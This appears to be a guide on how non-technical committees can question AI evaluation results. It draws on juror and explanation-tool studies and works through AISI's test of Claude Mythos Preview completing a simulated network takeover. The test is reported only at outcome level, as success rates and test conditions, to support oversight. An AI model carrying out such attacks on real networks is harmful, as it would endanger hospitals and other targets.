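The researchers tested the chatbot online with 316 people. Some saw only an explanation and a brief note about it. Others also questioned either the full chatbot or a limited version that pointed out what the explanation could not show but offered no alternative. All participants then took a test without the chatbot, answering ten questions about two new applicants. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

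| | No chatbot | Limited version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the chart could answer | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| Questions the chart could not answer | 29% | 50% | 66% |
| Questions the curves could not answer | 16% | 34% | 61% |

This is one of the few experiments that can distinguish better judgement from general doubt. People given the full version also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, with both the chart and the curves. If the full version had only made them sceptical, they would have said "cannot tell" more often to every kind of question and done worse on these.

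Participants scored far better after using the chatbot, but they did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand.

The gains may be smaller in ordinary use, because the chatbot drew on a list of common misreadings from the interviews and the test asked about the same kinds of misreading. Chatbot users also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. The online study did not include the ordinary chatbot from the interviews, so the evidence that the ordinary chatbot fails comes from nine people.

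Participants also had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, and they averaged only 11 or 12 in total. In the Delaware mock trial, where asking was optional, only 22% of jurors said they had asked anything. If using *Explanation Navigator* were optional, people might never ask the question that would reveal their mistake. When asking was required, 78% of questions went beyond what the explanation could show, which suggests that such mistakes are common enough to be worth looking for.

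### Reading a court judgment with an AI assistant

Long documents pose a different problem because the answer is usually there but hard to find. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system to help people without legal training understand a Chinese court judgment. It turns the judgment into a summary, a timeline, a diagram of the court's reasoning and a table of which evidence the court accepted. Readers can also ask an AI guide their own questions. Nearly everything on the screen links to the relevant passage in the judgment.

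Sixteen people each read two 14-page theft judgments, one as an ordinary PDF and one in JudgmentLens, and answered five questions about each. The researchers varied which case and which format came first.

| | PDF | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 14.7 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Felt understanding (out of 7) | 3.95 | 5.45 |
| Workload (out of 7, lower is better) | 4.61 | 2.96 |
| Comprehension score (out of 10) | 7.75 | 8.81 |

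The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in comprehension was not. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 2.2, so the system may have improved comprehension substantially or not at all. Readers felt that they understood much more, but this is not yet evidence that they did. A larger study might well find a real gain. Readers saved time without any sign that their comprehension suffered, which would matter to a committee with hundreds of pages to read.

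The experiment also can't show how much of the benefit came from asking questions, because participants had access to every part of the system at once. Eleven of the 16 ranked the summary as the most useful part, and only two chose the AI guide. The researchers had already checked the facts, rulings and linked passages by hand, so participants had few AI mistakes to catch. An unchecked system might be just as quick and pleasant to use but less accurate.

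Afterwards, the participants read a third judgment as a PDF and had five to eight minutes to ask DeepSeek, a general-purpose chatbot, any questions they wanted. Chen and colleagues treat this part as only exploratory because it always came last and used a different case. In interviews, one participant said that without having already read a similar case, "I would have been like a headless fly". Another didn't know what to ask because they didn't know which points were important. A third worried that the chatbot had omitted details as insignificant.

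That may be why participants valued the summary so highly. Newcomers can't ask about an issue until they know it exists, and they learn which issues exist from the summary. As a result, they may not ask about points the summary leaves out.

### What made an answer useful

The clearest gains from conversation came where the answerer had no reason to mislead. That condition is not enough, as the ordinary chatbot in the credit interviews shows, and it does not guarantee that an AI system's account of itself is accurate. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes explanations that readers find plausible from faithful ones, which reflect how the model actually reached its answer. An explanation can be clear and persuasive without being faithful, so a committee member who asks a model why it refused a request may get a sensible reason that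 had little to do with the refusal, even though nobody meant to deceive her.

People depend less on an answerer's honesty when they can check the evidence. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges, whose accuracy fell when the experts could argue but not present verified quotations. Accuracy was highest when the experts could present quotations but not argue, because arguments helped the side with the wrong answer. Of the human judges who filled in the feedback form, 81% said they mostly relied on quotations. For an AI evaluation result, the nearest equivalent to these quotations would be the model's responses to individual test items, though a company could still choose which ones to show.

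People may also mistake ease of use for the ability to check. After trying three ways of reading a judgment, participants in the JudgmentLens study rated the plain PDF 5.5 out of 7 for how easily they could verify what they had read, compared with 4.6 for JudgmentLens and 3.6 for DeepSeek. Yet they felt far more in control with JudgmentLens (6.2) and DeepSeek (5.1) than with the PDF (2.5), so readers can feel in control of a conversation even when they have no quick way to verify the answers.

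The third requirement is to know what to ask, and the debate experiments made this unusually easy. Judges saw both answers from the start, so even someone who knew nothing about the story could ask whether a crew member was missing. A director reading an AI evaluation result usually sees only one conclusion. None of these experiments used AI evaluation results, so it is unknown how often directors would think of the right question unaided.

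## Running a questioning session and checking what was understood

The organiser can't think of every question for the panel, but can teach its members enough beforehand that they think of more themselves. Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for questioning an AI evaluation result. The one described here combines steps that researchers have tried separately, mostly on mock jurors, so the case for it is largely an inference from research on courts.

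Two results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, show how each step might work. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described how Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, attacked a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10.

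Suppose a parliamentary committee with no technical members has to decide whether to recommend funding faster security upgrades at public hospitals. It has both results and can invite AISI and Anthropic to a hearing.

### Teaching the basics first

Members can't tell whether a test falls short if they don't know what a good one looks like, so they should be taught that before they get the result. The best evidence for this comes from a video about fingerprints, shoeprints and tyre marks. *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison* (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023) describes the video, which explains in about four and a half minutes how examiners compare prints and which statements the US Justice Department's guidelines allow an expert to make. For instance, an expert should not claim that his work is perfect because he has done thousands of examinations.

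In the first experiment, *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors* (2023), people who had watched the video gave lower ratings to five improper statements than people who had not. Because all five were improper, the video might only have made people more suspicious of experts. The second experiment, *Improving juror assessments of forensic testimony and its effects on decision-making* (2023), could check for this because it showed 641 adults a mock trial in which the forensic expert followed the guidelines in some versions and broke three of them in others.

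People who had not seen the video rated the two kinds of testimony about equally. Those who had seen it rated the expert who broke the guidelines lower, by 0.52 standard deviations for credibility and 0.67 for trustworthiness. A difference of 0.67 means that if we randomly picked two people who had seen the video, one who heard the improper testimony and one who heard the proper testimony, the first would have given the lower rating about 68% of the time. LaBat and colleagues conclude that the video can make jurors more sensitive to poor testimony without making them sceptical.

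However, the video named the same rules that the expert broke, so it might not help people notice other flaws. Participants apparently thought less of the expert, but the video didn't change their verdicts or how they rated the print evidence. A committee may need someone to explain how a weakness in a test affects the decision at hand.

Teaching can also make people more skeptical of evidence without making them better at judging it. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested a judge's instruction that warned jurors about faulty memory and badly run police line-ups. The 335 mock jurors watched a murder trial with either a weak or a strong identification. The odds of a conviction were 2.55 times as high with the standard instruction as with the new one, but the new one did not help jurors tell a strong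 identification from a weak one.

The video may have done better because it described both acceptable and unacceptable testimony, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. A sensible precaution is to show the committee one AI test result that supports its headline and one that doesn't. Both should be about something other than hacking, so that the lesson doesn't sway members' judgment of the AISI result.

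The organiser also has to choose who writes the lesson. Hans describes a video about how patents work, made by the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts. A small study found that the video greatly increased people's knowledge, but some patent lawyers objected that it gave the patent office's view and might bias jurors. A lesson on AI testing written by Anthropic would invite a similar objection. The committee's staff could write the lesson instead and let both AISI and Anthropic correct mistakes.

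The lesson should be short. According to the National Institute of Justice, some jurors in the Delaware mock trial complained of "technical overload" about matters that nobody really disputed. A quarter of the jurors also thought the samples had probably been contaminated, although neither side had suggested it, and the researchers advise experts to address such worries even when nobody raises them. Committee members might similarly worry that the model had attacked a real company, so the lesson should begin by explaining that the network was a simulation.

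### A glossary and a one-page checklist

In Delaware, notebooks and checklists were the only aids linked to better scores, though not conclusively. The hospital committee could use a glossary with one-sentence explanations of what a checkpoint is, what a simulated network contains, and what a token is (a small piece of text, often part of a word, that testers use to measure how much text a model takes in and produces). *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that technical figures without context can make a result harder to interpret, so the glossary should also explain why each term matters to the decision.

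A panel's checklist for AI results can draw on *Evaluation Cards*, for which Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers to work out what should accompany a published result. They then examined about 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. They warn that checklists can be a burden and that testers have seldom adopted this kind of paperwork, which is a good reason to keep a panel's version to one page.

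| Question | Answer for the simulated attack |
|---|---|
| What decision will the result inform? | Whether to pay for faster security upgrades at hospitals |
| Which model and version did the testers use? | Claude Mythos Preview, then a newer checkpoint |
| What counted as success? | All 32 steps, ending in control of the network |
| How many attempts were there? | 10 with each version |
| What help did the model have? | Access to the network, instructions to attack it, and up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
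| What made the task easier than a real attack? | No active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts |
| How did other models do? | GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts; Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps |
| Who ran the test, and has anyone repeated it? | AISI ran it; ask about repeats |

At several points in the Delaware checklist, jurors who answered "no" learned that the DNA analysis would not help them identify the robber. The hospital committee could agree on similar stopping points for its own checklist. For example, if nobody can say what counted as success, the members should ask for that information before they discuss any percentages.

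The checklist also shows that the test could understate or overstate the model's ability to attack a real network. The model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so AISI expects a larger token budget would have raised its score. The lack of defenders made the network easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody knows how far these two effects cancel out.

### What 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 can show

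A committee member could easily conclude that the newer version is twice as good. Ten attempts are too few to establish this. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a success rate, uses this formula:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

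| Version | Calculation | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier, 3 of 10 | (0.300 + 0.192 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384 | 11% to 60% |
| Newer, 6 of 10 | (0.600 + 0.192 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384 | 31% to 83% |

Two versions can differ even when their intervals overlap as much as these do, so it is better to test the difference directly. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the versions were equally good, those successes could have been distributed among the attempts in 167,960 equally likely ways. In 62,120 of these, or 37%, the split between the versions is at least as uneven as 3 and 6. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and its *p*-value of 0.37 is far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The newer version would have needed 9 successes in 10, against the earlier version's 3 in 10, to get below the threshold.

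Reading the 0.37 as the chance that the two versions are equally good is the same kind of mistake as the prosecutor's fallacy.

The test doesn't rule out an improvement. If the true rates were exactly 30% and 60%, a comparison with ten attempts each would give a p-value below the threshold only about one time in eight. AISI would need roughly 50 attempts with each version to detect a difference of that size four times out of five.

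A likelihood ratio better shows how far these attempts should change someone's mind. Two versions with true success rates of 30% and 60% would produce these exact results about 2.5 times as often as two versions that both succeed 45% of the time. A member who thought those two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of an improvement at about 72%. Further evidence for an improvement comes from a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version never finished.

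The committee can rely on a more modest claim, that the model can take over a small, poorly defended network once it has access. One completed attack would show that this is possible, and the model completed nine. Even the lowest rate in the first interval, 11%, would be worrying, because an attacker who succeeds that often and can try ten times has about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69). This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the failures, though active defenders would be more likely to notice them.

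Both intervals apply only to this simulated network. They account for chance variation between attempts but not for differences between networks, and running a thousand more attempts on the same simulation wouldn't change that.

### Collecting the questions

Members should read the results alone and each send the chair two or three questions before the hearing, because most people may ask nothing when asking is optional, as it was in Delaware. Nobody seems to have tested required questions on a real panel, and some members would no doubt send weak questions just to meet the requirement. But a weak question takes only a minute or two to deal with, and a confused member who stays silent may vote without understanding the results.

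It is hard to find out what an unclear question meant if questions are unsigned, as in Arizona. A committee could instead have members sign their questions, and the chair could read them out without names. The chair should collect more questions during a break after the presentations, because some confusion starts only when people hear an explanation.

The hospital committee's list should eventually include questions like these:

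- Did both versions get the same instructions, tools and token limit?
- At which steps did the unfinished attempts stop, and why?
- How hard is it to gain the network access that AISI gave the model?
- Which of the 32 steps would normally set off an alarm?
- Which version can outsiders use, and what safeguards does it have?
- How closely do hospital networks resemble the simulated one?

The question about unfinished attempts is easy to overlook. AISI reports that the earlier version completed 22 steps on average. Since three attempts completed all 32, the other seven must have averaged only about 18. It also matters why an attempt stopped. Cooling Tower was meant to test attacks on the systems that control industrial equipment, but the earlier version got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching them. Its failure therefore revealed little about how well it could attack those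 systems.

If the members don't think of these questions themselves, an outside adviser can add them. The adviser should wait until the members have sent in their own, because a ready-made list might discourage them from thinking about what they don't understand.

### Who should answer

AISI knows how it ran the test, and Anthropic knows how the two versions differ and which safeguards apply to its customers. Neither is the best source on hospital networks, so the committee also needs to hear from someone who runs one.

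Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answers. The chair could put each question first to whoever has direct knowledge, then ask the other side what it would add or dispute. The debate experiments suggest this is better than questioning one source. A joint note on what AISI and Anthropic agree on might keep members from doubting both, though nobody has tested this with a panel.

Often only one party has reported a score. Reuel and colleagues found this for 98.2% of the pairings of model and test in their collection. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. If only the developer has run a test, an independent specialist can still explain what the test usually misses, but the committee should record that nobody else has checked the score.

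### Following up, and recording what nobody answered

The first answer to a question often leaves out the important part, so the organiser should plan for fewer questions, with time for at least one follow-up to each. For example, if a member asks whether a hospital's security team would have stopped the attack, AISI can truthfully answer that its simulation had no defenders, but the member still doesn't know what defenders would have changed. A good follow-up would be to ask for something that people can check, such as which steps would leave traces in a hospital's logs.

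The committee should also talk privately before the witnesses leave, so it can call them back if members disagree about what an answer meant. Discussion may also help people use what they heard. *Individual versus group decision making*, a mock-jury experiment, found that cross-examination that exposed specific flaws made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the evidence, partly by making their deliberation more productive.

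A clerk should write down every question that went unanswered and why, because members may otherwise remember that someone raised a problem but forget that nobody resolved it. If nobody knows the answer, as when AISI says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, more testing could settle the question. If Anthropic knows but declines to say because the information is confidential, a trusted reviewer could look at it. If the committee runs out of time, a letter after the hearing would deal with the remaining questions.

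### Why asking people whether they understood is not enough

Organisers often check a session by asking people whether they followed it. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) reports a survey in which 21 users of an AI risk dashboard rated statements such as "I understand what the displayed score represents", and 20 gave that statement one of the two highest ratings. The ratings show that users found the score clear, but they don't show whether users read it correctly.

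In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both how well people felt they understood a dashboard and how well they actually understood it. They built the dashboard to show whether a system for suggesting job vacancies treats groups of people fairly, and tested it on 35 human resources workers and 35 job seekers. After a tutorial of about nine minutes, participants took a test on how the dashboard and its measures worked. They then used the dashboard for three tasks and took the test again. The median score was 39.6% the first time and 43.2% the second.

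Participants' ratings of how well they understood the measures depended on their prior familiarity with such measures and did not correspond to their test scores. An organiser who relied on these ratings would therefore have learned mostly about participants' backgrounds. JudgmentLens readers also felt they understood much more, but their scores did not clearly rise.

Most participants did correctly identify the group the system disadvantaged most. Apparently people can read the right answer off a screen without understanding the measure behind it. That may be enough for a simple decision, but someone who can't explain the measure will struggle to notice when it no longer applies. Verheyden and colleagues recommend that such tools check users' understanding before important decisions.

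Their test is a useful model because six of its nine questions required a written answer. When people choose from a list, they can often recognise a correct answer they could not have produced themselves, and they can also guess. Someone who guesses on six true-or-false questions has about an 11% chance of getting at least five right.

### Making understanding something others can test

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe a much more demanding method in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026). They worry that a good safety case no longer proves that anyone understands it, because companies work under time pressure and AI tools can write documents that look coherent. Their method separates the understanding contained in the documents from the decision-maker's own understanding, and requires a written justification for each.

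Specialists prepare the first document, the "understanding basis". It adds checks to a safety case on whether the argument holds together, rests on evidence, uses simplifications that are accurate enough for the decision, and fits with what people in other fields know. For example, AISI's simulated network is a simplification that may be accurate enough to show that undefended networks are at risk, but not to predict how often attacks on hospitals would succeed.

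The decision-maker then writes a "personal understanding statement", in which they claim to understand the basis well enough to make this decision. They have to show that they understand the argument for safety, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why they face this decision and not another. A member of the hospital committee might understand the AISI result perfectly and still not have considered whether staff training would protect hospitals better than new equipment.

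For each of these subjects, the decision-maker has to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The tasks below adapt the method to the hospital committee.

| Ability | Task | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Describe the AISI result to a colleague without notes | The colleague can restate it correctly, including the lack of defenders |
| Reason | Say why 6 of 10 against 3 of 10 does not establish an improvement | The member refers to the small number of attempts |
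| Predict | Write down how a larger token budget or active defenders would change the success rate | The member expects a rise with the first and a fall with the second |
| Challenge | Find the errors that an expert has planted in a summary of the result | The member finds them and explains why they are wrong |
| Revise | Name evidence that would change the recommendation | The evidence is specific and someone could obtain it |

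In one of the tests that Barrett and colleagues propose, an expert plants two or three errors without telling the decision-maker how many there are. One error might be the false statement that AISI's network had a security team. Another might be an unjustified conclusion from correct figures, such as that AISI had proved the newer version to be twice as capable. A decision-maker who catches only the first has remembered the facts without following what they imply.

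Their scoring requires the decision-maker to find every planted error but doesn't penalise well-argued false alarms, so someone who objects to nearly everything could pass. It would be better to also count how often members reject sound statements, or to give half the members a summary with no errors.

Decision-makers also have to list what they don't grasp and say whether the decision depends on it. The list might look like this for one member of the committee:

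| Point | How well the member grasps it | Does the decision depend on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model chooses its next step | Not at all | No | Record the gap |
| Whether the newer version is better | Partly | No, because both versions completed the attack | Record the gap |
| How closely hospital networks resemble the simulation | Partly | Yes | Find out, rely on a specialist for stated reasons, or postpone the decision |

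This may be the most practical part of the method, because a busy member doesn't have to learn everything. The member can stop worrying about whether 6 of 10 is a real improvement and spend the time on hospital networks. Members can also rely on someone else's understanding, as long as they say whose it is and why they trust it. Barrett and colleagues admit that this gets difficult when a chief executive relies on a technical director, who relies on a research head, who relies on the safety engineers.

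There is little evidence for the method. Four people applied it for 12 weeks to an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding system. They devised tests for all five abilities but had not tried them on decision-makers or taken the tests themselves. Writing the personal statements made team members admit to gaps in their understanding of an argument they had helped to build. That is encouraging, but the team was reporting on its own method. The tests might be too slow, too easy to rehearse for, or unacceptable to elected politicians. Some also rely on decision-makers to mark their own answers, which has the same problem as asking people whether they understood.

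A committee could try a small version in half an hour. Each member would write a three-sentence explanation, make one prediction before AISI gives its view, and check a one-page summary for errors.

### How a session fails

Silence is hard to interpret because the members may have understood everything, or they may not know where to begin. The chair can find out by asking each of them to write down the main reason the result might not apply to hospitals. If most leave the page blank or write the same vague phrase, the chair should go back to the checklist with them.

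Another warning sign is when members ask only about credentials, such as where AISI's testers studied and how long they have worked in security, and nothing about the missing defenders. Some interest in credentials is reasonable, but Arizona jurors seldom asked experts about them. If most of a committee's questions are about credentials, the members have probably stopped following the content and are deciding whom to trust. The chair could ask the witness to go through one attempt from start to finish, which would give members something concrete to ask about.

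Organisers find it harder to notice when members become more confident without giving better answers, because the session then feels like a success. Suppose members get half of a set of true-or-false questions right before the session and say they are 60% sure of each answer. Afterwards they still get half right, on new questions of similar difficulty, but say they are 85% sure. Their average Brier score worsens from 0.26 to 0.37. The organiser can see this only by recording both answers and confidence before and after the session.

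Members who have only become more doubtful can also seem to have understood the evidence. To check for this, the organiser can ask them before and after the hearing how likely they think two claims are. The first is that the model can take over a small, undefended network, which the completed attacks strongly support. The second is that the newer version is better at this than the earlier one, which the same attempts support only weakly. If belief in both claims falls by the same amount, the hearing has only made the committee more sceptical. In that case, the chair should return to the nine completed attacks before the vote and ask what they do show.
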